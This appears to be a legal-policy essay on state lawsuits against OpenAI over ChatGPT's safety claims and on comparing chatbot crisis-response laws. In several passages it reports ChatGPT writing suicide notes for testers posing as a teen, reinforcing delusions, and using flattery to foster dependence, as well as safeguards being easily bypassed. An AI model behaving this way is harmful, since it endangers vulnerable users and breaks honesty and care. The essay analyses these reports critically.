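|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | The free version did not check ages, and ChatGPT wrote suicide notes for testers posing as a 13-year-old girl | The tests came before later safeguards |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI gave GPT-4o one week of safety evaluation, and Altman overruled staff who wanted more time | This is an aspiration |
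| A safety research team would get 20% of OpenAI's computing power | It got 1–2%, mostly on old hardware | Customers did not choose ChatGPT for this reason |
| Social media posts promoted ChatGPT for managing health | People using AI misdiagnosed themselves as often as people without it | The posts did not promise a diagnosis |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | AI chatbots made errors in about 45% of answers about news | Nobody takes this literally |

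The health posts are most relevant to an incidental emergency. The complaint cites a trial in which two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. The AI correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The state says OpenAI's advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT could make mistakes. A notice inside ChatGPT may not correct the impression an advertisement has made, although it would help OpenAI argue that reasonable users knew about the risk.

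Some of the state's evidence is weaker. It relies on research into companion and therapy chatbots, whose design may be quite different from ChatGPT's. The state also alleges that OpenAI had no way to tell parents about their children's conversations, but later acknowledges that parents who link accounts can get alerts in "limited situations".

The state also argues in its complaint that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits. That is hard to show, because hundreds of millions of people find ChatGPT useful. The state would do better to attack a narrower practice that has no obvious benefit, such as detecting suicidal messages and doing nothing in response.

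Florida wants OpenAI to pay damages and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and to return profits. It also wants orders requiring the company to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and to change how it collects children's data. "Wilful" includes violations that the company should have known about. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. A post that 100,000 parents saw could be one violation, with a maximum penalty of $10,000, or 100,000 violations, with a maximum of $1 billion. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the courts penalised roughly 240,000 separate communications at $1,250 each.

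The requested orders do not specify how ChatGPT should respond to someone who reports an overdose. Even if a state won this case, designers might learn little about what to build.

OpenAI can also argue that the state's claim falls outside the Florida statute, which does not apply to "a claim for personal injury or death". The state can reply that penalties and orders about marketing are not compensation for an injury. That reply is much less convincing if the state seeks damages for deaths under the same statute. The exclusion does not cover the state's negligence and product claims, but the state has to prove causation in the ordinary way for those.

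PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the suit. On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply while the case continues. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* lists that request as under deliberation.

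### The eight state suits

A coalition of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI in June, and OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states filed separate suits but coordinated them, share lawyers and use long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They cite its promise of computing power for safety research, its non-profit origins, and the ratings that presented its app as suitable from age 12 or 13.

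The states contrast these claims with examples of ChatGPT giving dangerous medical advice, reinforcing delusions, and assisting or failing to discourage violence and suicide. They allege that its safeguards are easy to bypass and that OpenAI ignored internal warnings and did not test new models enough. They also argue that ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of emotion are ways of making users dependent on it.

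Each state sues under its own consumer law, and some add other claims. Nebraska sues under its Consumer Protection Act, its Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). Montana adds privacy claims, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. State consumer laws generally allow penalties and orders to stop a practice, but the maximum penalty varies. Iowa's is $40,000 per violation, four times Florida's.

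*Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said the attorneys general "refuse to accept" Altman's remark that the technology's benefits justify tolerating "some bad things happening". The federal unfairness test does allow some harm if the benefits are large enough. But Altman's remark is a poor answer to a deception claim, because a product can do more good than harm and still be less safe than its maker says.

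OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said it wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. Calling its protections "industry-leading" is a claim about safety, so the states may want to know which competitors OpenAI compared itself with.

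Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. With this many courts involved, judges could easily disagree about the same sentence.

### Testing one sentence

OpenAI describes safety as "core to our mission" on a page about its approach to safety. This is a real claim about the company's priorities, but a weak basis for a lawsuit. A parent cannot tell from it what ChatGPT will do, and a company can sincerely care about safety and still do a bad job. Courts tend to treat such statements as puffery, vague praise that no reasonable buyer takes as fact.

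The claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", from a LinkedIn post quoted in Florida's complaint, is more useful to the state. A parent would reasonably take "by default" to mean that a teenager gets meaningful protection without anyone having to turn it on. OpenAI can argue that "helps" means only some improvement and that "safe" is too vague to test, but "by default" is a definite claim about the settings.

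Whether a reasonable parent would rely on the claim depends on the audience and how easily they could check it. The post is aimed at parents, who can't see how ChatGPT responds to suicidal teenagers across thousands of conversations. Even parents who know that no software is perfectly safe may let a 14-year-old use ChatGPT alone because of the post, which is enough to make the claim material.

To test the claim, the state could open accounts for 16-year-olds, keep the default settings, and send 1,000 messages about suicidal thoughts and overdoses, then send the same messages from adult accounts. If ChatGPT gives 80 dangerous answers on both sets of accounts, the claim is false even on OpenAI's modest reading. If it gives 80 on the adult accounts and 40 on the teenage ones, the protections do help, and the parties will argue about whether a parent would call a 4% failure rate "safe". The state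 should also test what happens when a teenager uses ChatGPT without an account or lies about their age.

The date of the test matters too. Adam Raine died in April 2025, and the researchers who posed as teenagers published their results that August. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Florida's lawyers recorded the LinkedIn post in June 2026. OpenAI could therefore object that Florida is judging a claim about the current ChatGPT by an older version's failures. The state needs results from the period when the post was online, or internal documents showing that OpenAI made the claim without good evidence.

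The Youth AI Safety Institute's disputed report of missing parental alerts is more recent, but it is evidence about a different promise. Parents get alerts only if they link accounts. OpenAI's promise to notify those parents is easier to test than the LinkedIn claim because a tester can check whether an alert arrives.

Part of this argument would be simpler under Canada's Competition Act, which requires a company that makes a claim about a product's performance to prove that it based the claim on adequate and proper testing. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can decide that a company has misled consumers and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

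### What the FTC has done

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion-like chatbots on children, and what they tell parents about the risks. The FTC can demand such reports for a study, and the orders did not accuse any company of breaking the law. The answers could still be useful evidence, because what a company says about its tests can be compared with its advertising.

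Three months later, the FTC moved in the other direction by cancelling its own 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that could generate fake customer reviews. The agency concluded that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. The decision suggests the FTC is somewhat reluctant to blame the maker of a general tool for what people might do with it. But a company that falsely promises its assistant is safe is itself deceiving people, not just supplying a tool that users could deceive people with.

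The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over how a general-purpose assistant handled an emergency. States have moved faster, and Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted that they would not wait for the federal government to act.

### Private claims under California's unfair competition law

California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The word "unlawful" lets a claimant sue over a violation of almost any other law, and Zane Shamblin's parents use it to invoke the rules on practising psychotherapy without a licence. The woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe combines a claim under the statute with claims for negligence, defective design and failure to warn, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

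Since 2004, private claimants have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. If they complain about a false statement, they normally also have to show that they relied on it. A subscriber who paid because of a safety promise can show both, as customers did in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011) after buying locks wrongly labelled as made in the United States. This will be harder for someone who used the free version, and for Doe, who is suing over another person's use of ChatGPT.

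The money available is also small compared with the harm. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that private claimants can recover only money or property in which they have an ownership interest, not damages. The student might get back a subscription fee but could not recover the cost of a liver transplant, because the AI company never received that money.

Families mainly gain the chance to ask for a court order. The Raines want an order requiring OpenAI to verify ages, provide parental controls and automatically end conversations about suicide methods. Such an order could protect people who never sue, but a judge should first hear evidence on whether ending those conversations would do more harm than good.

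Public authorities can ask for penalties under the same law without showing that they lost money. California's attorney general used the law in November 2026 in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safeguards during its internal tests of AI agents.

### Whether this punishes companies for talking about safety

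Much of Florida's evidence against OpenAI comes from the company's own statements about safety. The complaint uses OpenAI's reassurances to argue that it was deceptive, and its admissions to argue that it knew the reassurances were wrong. For example, the complaint quotes OpenAI's 2023 acknowledgement that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes, and its later admission that GPT-4o had been too agreeable. A lawyer who read the complaint might advise every AI company to stop publishing such statements.

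In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), an activist sued Nike under California's consumer laws over its public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories. The state's Supreme Court held that Nike's statements were commercial speech, which the First Amendment does not protect if it is misleading. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without deciding the question. Nike then settled. While the case was pending, it had decided not to publish its next corporate responsibility report.

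The usual reply is that companies can avoid liability by telling the truth. An honest statement such as "our safeguards become less reliable in long conversations" makes a claim of deception harder to prove if customers see it. OpenAI has a problem if its advertising reassures parents while only its technical papers describe the failures. A rule that discourages that combination seems useful.

But the reply does not fully answer the objection, because even an accurate admission can help a claimant prove negligence, and a company can't always predict how a jury will read a sentence about safety. Courts can reduce the problem by treating research papers and policy essays differently from advertisements, and by requiring proof that a promise about the future was dishonest or unfounded when the company made it. A company that changes its plans has not necessarily lied, but it has a much weaker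 excuse if it keeps advertising the old promise.

### The company that promises little

A company can avoid much of the law on deception by promising almost nothing. The furniture shop never told customers that its bot could handle a suicidal message, so there is little to compare with the bot's reply about orders. An AI company could remove every safety claim from its website without making its assistant any safer. Customers would no longer be falsely reassured, but the student would still get the same wrong answer about the tablets.

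A company's silence about a danger can be legally unfair even when it isn't deceptive. In its 1984 *International Harvester* decision, the FTC considered tractors that could spray hot fuel over a driver who opened the tank. The accidents were so rare that the FTC did not think the company's silence had deceived buyers. It still held that failing to warn them properly was unfair, because the injuries were severe and an effective warning would have cost little.

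A state could make a similar argument about an assistant that confidently reassures people about overdoses. The state would need evidence that this happens often enough, or causes serious enough harm, to count as substantial injury, and that users can't reasonably avoid the harm. The company would answer that users can call a doctor, which is a good answer for someone with time to compare advice but not for a student the assistant has just told to go to sleep.

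## Compare proposals for minimum behaviour

An adult using a coding assistant writes that they took an overdose an hour ago, then asks why their program still crashes. Under negligence law, a jury might decide years later whether the assistant's reply was good enough. With a minimum behaviour standard, the company would know in advance what an assistant must do, or never do, in such an emergency.

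Legislators, regulators, developers and scholars have all proposed standards for minimum behaviour. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, 16 of which had become law by the end of July. The proposals can be compared on six questions: which systems they cover, what triggers them, what the assistant must do, what it must not do, who checks compliance, and what happens to a company that fails to comply. The first two matter most, because even a strict rule is no help to someone whose assistant or emergency it leaves out.

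### Companion laws in California and New York

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which it defines by capability as AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can plausibly do that, whatever their makers sell them for. CalMatters (2025) reported that the law covers ChatGPT, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* warns that it could apply to general-purpose chatbots even if companionship is not their main function.

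The law exempts a bot "used only for" customer service, technical assistance and a few similar purposes, so it probably exempts the furniture shop's bot and a tool that only helps people write code. A user's lawyer could argue, though, that someone who confides in the coding tool is no longer using it only for technical assistance. A general-purpose assistant is much harder to exempt, even when a programmer is using it for code, because other people use it to discuss personal matters such as divorce.

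New York's law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, took effect two months earlier and is narrower. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three, so an assistant that never brings up a user's feelings first would be outside the law. The section also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could argue that this describes ChatGPT, and it certainly describes a coding assistant. A company can therefore use marketing to take its assistant outside the law without making users any safer.

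Both laws apply when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. New York's law defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, so it would not cover the student who accidentally took too many tablets or someone with chest pain. California's law does not define the term, but the ordinary meaning of self-harm leads to the same result.

When a user triggers either law, the system must refer them to a crisis service such as a suicide hotline. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* also requires reasonable efforts to detect and address the danger. California's law requires a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm.

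According to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, New York's attorney general enforces the state's law and can seek up to $15,000 a day. In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A family would still have to prove that the missing referral caused the harm. But California's duties add to those under other laws, so a company can't defeat a negligence claim just by showing that it displayed a hotline number.

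From July 2027, companies must also report to California how many referrals they made in the previous year. These counts will not show whether anyone got help.

The two states' newest laws focus on children and do nothing for the adult with the overdose. In September 2026, California required chatbot developers to assess the risks to children every year and submit to independent audits (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026). The state also limited chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). From 1 January, New York's October law bans a dozen features of companion chatbots for users under 18 (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

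### State laws for any public chatbot

Some states' chatbot laws now apply whether or not the chatbot is a companion. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) covers publicly available software that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". That describes ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not avoid the law by showing that people rarely use it for friendship. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) uses a very similar definition. Colorado's duties begin in January 2027 and Idaho's in July. Nebraska's act, which has almost the same name as Idaho's, starts on the same day, according to WashU Law.

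But these laws have exemptions that matter to the programmer. Idaho exempts software "primarily designed and marketed for use by developers or researchers" and chatbots used only for technical assistance. BillTrack50 (2026) also lists applications primarily for developers among Colorado's exemptions. So the state laws that most clearly cover a general-purpose assistant may not cover a dedicated coding assistant.

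In Idaho, the company must make reasonable efforts to refer users to crisis services when their messages concern suicidal thoughts. The attorney general can seek $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000, or actual damages if those are greater. The act creates no right for families to sue and, under its terms, it does not support a private claim under any other law. This restriction is significant because claimants can often use the violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence.

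Idaho also protects a model's developer from liability under the act when another company offers the chatbot to the public. The act therefore puts the whole duty on the deployer, even if the developer knows far more about how the model behaves in a crisis. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns that companies that license chatbots may have little visibility into their design or control over it.

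Other states have widened the trigger or the response. Connecticut and Rhode Island include threats to other people, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), while Georgia and Washington include eating disorders. Oregon's law, which starts in January 2027, requires "additional intervention" if a user keeps expressing distress after a referral. The law doesn't define the phrase, and the Future of Privacy Forum asks whether companies will have to do more than provide resources. A Virginia bill that did not pass was clearer because it would have required companies to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours. None of these additions would cover a heart attack or an accidental overdose.

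JCOTS argues that distinguishing companions from other chatbots makes little sense in policy, because the harms come from the underlying technology and design, whatever a company calls its product. It suggests covering all AI chatbots under a single definition and exempting a system only if the company has demonstrated its safeguards or if the system has built-in limits, such as a three-hour maximum session or no memory between conversations.

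Exempting systems with proven safeguards would suit the furniture shop's bot. Exempting systems with built-in limits, such as short sessions, would work badly in an emergency. A short session may prevent dependence, but a person can report an overdose in their first message.

### Rules in other countries

The UK's Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines and services where users share content, so a private conversation with an assistant can fall outside it. In February 2026, the government announced that it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. Encouraging suicide is a crime in England, so those duties would give companies a strong reason to stop their assistants from doing it. They would not obviously require an assistant to help the programmer, because a reply that ignores an overdose is not illegal content.

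Australia has an enforceable code under its own Online Safety Act. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes the country's accountability rules as very strong and its approach as strong on "locks and blocks", meaning limits on who can use a service and what it can show them, particularly if they are children. But a useful answer matters more than an age check to an adult who has already taken an overdose.

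China's internet regulator went much further in the draft rules on human-like AI it published in December 2025. If a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, a person had to take over the conversation, and the company had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft applied to services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users, so it probably would not have covered a coding assistant.

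A rule like this would be very expensive for an assistant as popular as ChatGPT. If 1.2 million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning and each takeover lasted half an hour, OpenAI would need 15,000 full-time staff, even with no false alarms.

Canada's proposed Online Harms Act covered social media, not private conversations with an assistant, and it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The EU has not specified how assistants should respond in emergencies either. Fraser and colleagues note that its AI Act treated companion chatbots as low-risk, with only basic transparency duties, so legal accountability for them depends mainly on the EU's new product liability directive.

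### Federal bills and the future of state law

Congress has not passed a chatbot law, and the bills that would require a crisis response mostly cover minors. The SAFE BOTs Act would require a protocol for referring minors to crisis hotlines, and the KIDS Act, which the House has passed, would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources.

The SAFE BOTs Act would also stop states from passing laws on the same matters. If it became law, companies could argue that it overrides Idaho's suicide protocol even for adults, although the federal bill would give adults no equivalent protection.

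The White House wants to override state law more broadly. Its March 2026 framework calls for one national standard to replace conflicting state AI laws, but would let states enforce their consumer and child protection laws (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). The framework also recommends that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully. That should matter less to the programmer, who has harmed nobody else, than to someone injured in an attack that an assistant helped to plan.

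Tran expects a specific duty like California's crisis protocol to survive such a limit, because a company that never built the protocol is at fault whatever its users did. A duty to keep monitoring users and adapting safeguards would be easier to challenge, since a developer could argue that the state was really punishing it for its users' conduct. States may therefore choose narrow rules even if broader ones would help more people.

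The AI LEAD Act is one of two other federal proposals that address liability rather than particular replies. Introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, it would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. This would largely defeat OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, but a claimant would still have to prove what a safer assistant should have done.

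The SAFE AI Act, which is separate from the SAFE BOTs Act, is still a discussion draft. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and would not override stronger state laws. The programmer is a user, not a third party, so it would probably add nothing to their claim.

### What developers require of their own models

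OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. Under the rule "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", the December 2025 version tells the assistant to give clear safety guidance and encourage professional help when someone faces death or serious injury, but not to take direct action, such as phoning the authorities, without being asked. OpenAI ranks this rule above instructions from deployers and users, so a software company that limits the assistant to coding should not be able to switch the rule off.

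Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude is more explicit about deployers, which it calls operators. It says Claude should tell users what it can't help with and "point them to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk", regardless of the operator's instructions. A user can have Claude stop suggesting professional help during personal conversations, but only if there are no signs of risk. The constitution does not cover some specialised models.

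Both developers' rules apply in more situations than the state laws do. They cover the student's accidental overdose and a user with chest pain, and they apply even when the assistant is supposed to discuss only code. The furniture shop bot's reply about orders conflicts with both sets of rules.

Enforcement is weak because each company checks its own model and can rewrite its rules. Fraser and colleagues consider OpenAI's approach world-leading on unhealthy relationships with chatbots but light on accountability and transparency. A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a product follows it, as the disappearing crisis banner in ChatGPT Health showed.

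The rules can still matter in court. If OpenAI's assistant ignored the programmer's overdose, the programmer could cite the Model Spec as evidence that OpenAI foresaw such emergencies and thought a better answer was feasible. This evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires.

### An open-ended duty and a liability shield

Fraser and colleagues think that even the best existing rules combined would not be enough. Most rules target particular harms, vulnerable groups or procedures. They want companies that offer companion chatbots to owe users a general, open-ended duty of care. This duty would require empathy and responsiveness, and would take account of the power a company gains from controlling an intimate relationship.

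The argument from intimacy applies less well to the programmer, who may have discussed only code with the assistant. A statutory duty could still help by settling whether the company had to act at all, which the common law leaves in doubt when an assistant merely ignores an emergency. A regulator could also enforce it before anyone was hurt. But a duty to be empathetic and responsive would give designers little guidance on what to build.

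Companies may also fear the legal consequences of helping, which a liability shield would address. Existing Good Samaritan laws probably don't protect a commercial assistant, so legislators would have to write a new rule. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, asks policymakers to clarify safe harbours (conditions under which a company avoids liability) for companies that must balance users' immediate safety against their privacy.

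A shield that covered only reasonable help would change little in a negligence claim, because a company that took reasonable care should win anyway. It could matter more in a strict liability claim, which a careful company can lose, or if a company reported an emergency in good faith and was wrong. Legislators could extend the shield to ordinary carelessness, but that might protect the company whose assistant told the student to go to sleep.

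A better liability shield would protect a company whose assistant sent someone to hospital unnecessarily, but not one whose assistant carelessly told them to stay at home. An unnecessary visit can be expensive and frightening, but it usually does much less harm than untreated poisoning.

### The six answers

The table includes only the parts of each rule that bear on an emergency.

| Rule or proposal | Systems covered | Trigger | Must do | Must not do | Who checks | If the company fails |
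|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer to a crisis service | Produce suicide or self-harm content | State suicide prevention office receives reports; courts | Private suits for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York companion law | Systems designed to simulate a relationship | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Try to detect and address the danger; refer | No separate ban for adults | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
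| Idaho, from July 2027 | Most public chatbots | Suicidal thoughts | Make reasonable efforts to refer | Claim to provide professional mental health care | Attorney general | $1,000 per violation up to $500,000, or actual damages |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Most public chatbots | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer to a crisis service | Pose as a licensed professional | Attorney general receives reports | State enforcement |
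| Oregon, from January 2027 | Chatbots that behave like companions | Thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or intent to self-harm | Refer, then intervene further if distress continues | Mostly limits on content for minors | Courts; companies publish reports | Private suits for $1,000 per violation or actual damages |
| UK plan of February 2026 | All AI chatbots | Illegal content | Reduce the risk of such content | Encourage suicide | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue |
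| China's December 2025 draft | Human-like, emotional services | Explicit talk of suicide or self-harm | Hand over to a person; contact a guardian or emergency contact | Encourage suicide or self-harm | Internet regulator | Regulatory orders |
| Australia's code | Online services, including companion chatbots | Risk of children seeing harmful material | Restrict children's access | Expose children to self-harm material | eSafety Commissioner | Civil penalties |
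| AI LEAD Act | AI systems generally | Injury from a defect | Provide a safe design and adequate warnings | No specific replies banned | Courts | Damages |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's models | Imminent danger | Give safety guidance; encourage professional help | Encourage self-harm | OpenAI | No direct penalty |
| Anthropic's constitution | Main Claude models | Risk to life | Point to emergency services or basic safety information | Let a deployer switch this off | Anthropic | No direct penalty |
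| Open-ended duty of care | Companion chatbots | Any harm within the duty | Respond with care | Abuse power over users | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute |
| Liability shield | Depends on the statute | An emergency | Give reasonable help | Give careless reassurance | Courts | Loss of protection |

### The programmer's overdose

If the programmer is using a dedicated coding product, most of the statutes probably require nothing. New York and Idaho exempt such products fairly clearly, Colorado apparently does too, and California exempts those used only for technical assistance. The British plan and the Australian code would not prescribe an answer, so the assistant could fix the program, ignore the overdose and still comply with all of these measures.

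The result changes if the programmer is using an ordinary general-purpose assistant and took the overdose on purpose. California's law probably requires a referral to a crisis service. Colorado's will from January, and Idaho's will from July if a past overdose counts as a message about suicidal thoughts. The company can still dispute that the assistant is a companion under New York's law.

An assistant might satisfy these laws by displaying the number for 988, the national suicide and crisis line, and then fixing the program. That would be a poor answer medically, because someone who took an overdose an hour ago needs an ambulance or poison control first, and calling a counsellor who then redirects them would delay that help. Oregon would require more intervention if the user expressed further distress, but a programmer who went straight back to talking about code might never trigger that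 requirement.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules come closest to what the programmer needs, since their assistants should point to urgent help even inside the coding product. Neither developer requires a person to step in, whereas China's draft did for the services it covered. The unsuccessful Virginia bill would have made the company try to alert the emergency services within 24 hours, which is far too slow for someone who may have only a few hours in which treatment works best.

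If the programmer adds that the overdose was an accident, the medical danger may be the same, but the state laws probably no longer require a referral, because the programmer has expressed neither suicidal thoughts nor self-harm. The developers' rules still apply, and so does negligence law if the assistant wrongly says that the dose is safe.

A very short reply could satisfy all the American rules: "Please call 911 or poison control now, even if you feel fine. If you meant to hurt yourself, you can also call or text 988. The code can wait." A developer could train a model to give this reply in a coding product as easily as in any other, so the effort required is a weak reason to exempt coding tools.

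### Fixed scripts or open standards

With a fixed script, designers know what to build, and a regulator can easily check compliance by sending a message about an overdose and seeing whether the right phone number appears. The furniture shop could copy the script without hiring a psychiatrist. If Tran is right, a narrow rule also has a better chance of surviving a federal attempt to override state law.

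But even the existing scripts leave someone to decide when a user has expressed suicidal thoughts. Hanson describes a test in which a user had been wondering about death lately, but not how or when it would happen. The model treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources. California requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, but Hanson knows of no highly accurate or universally validated method of predicting intent that works at scale outside clinical settings. Connecticut requires "clinical best practices", which a court or regulator would similarly have to interpret.

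Better detection also intrudes on privacy, because a company has to analyse intimate conversations and infer things about users' mental health. Laws such as Washington's health privacy law restrict this. A duty to find every hidden sign of danger could require more surveillance than many users would accept.

Requiring a script can also keep a bad practice in place. Legislators have mostly chosen hotline referrals, even though there is little evidence that users act on them. A company that must display a hotline number may have little reason to find out whether a different response would work better. Under an open standard, the required response can change with the evidence, and the standard can cover chest pain or an accidental overdose without a new statute.

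If a standard is too open, a company may withdraw its service because it is unsure what the standard requires. In 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct. According to DLA Piper (2025), he thought the bill might effectively ban children from using conversational bots. A vague duty to respond well to emergencies could similarly lead a cautious company to make its assistant refuse any conversation about health.

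It is probably best to fix the response to obvious emergencies and leave subtler cases to an open standard. If a user says outright that someone's life is in danger now, the assistant should say that the situation is urgent and name a suitable emergency service, whatever caused the danger and whatever product the assistant is part of. It should not offer baseless reassurance, and a deployer should not be able to turn the response off. False alarms would do little harm because the rule only requires the assistant to say something.

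An assistant needs more judgement to respond to Scott Winters's odd twinges or to hints of depression across months of messages, and to decide whether to involve a person or call the police. A rule can require reasonable care and testing in these cases, but no fixed sentence would suit every user.

A company might still treat the fixed response as its only duty. California's law has the right safeguard, because it preserves every other duty the company owes. Idaho's restriction on private claims is a poor model, because a family could prove that the company broke the rule and still be unable to use that violation to support its case.
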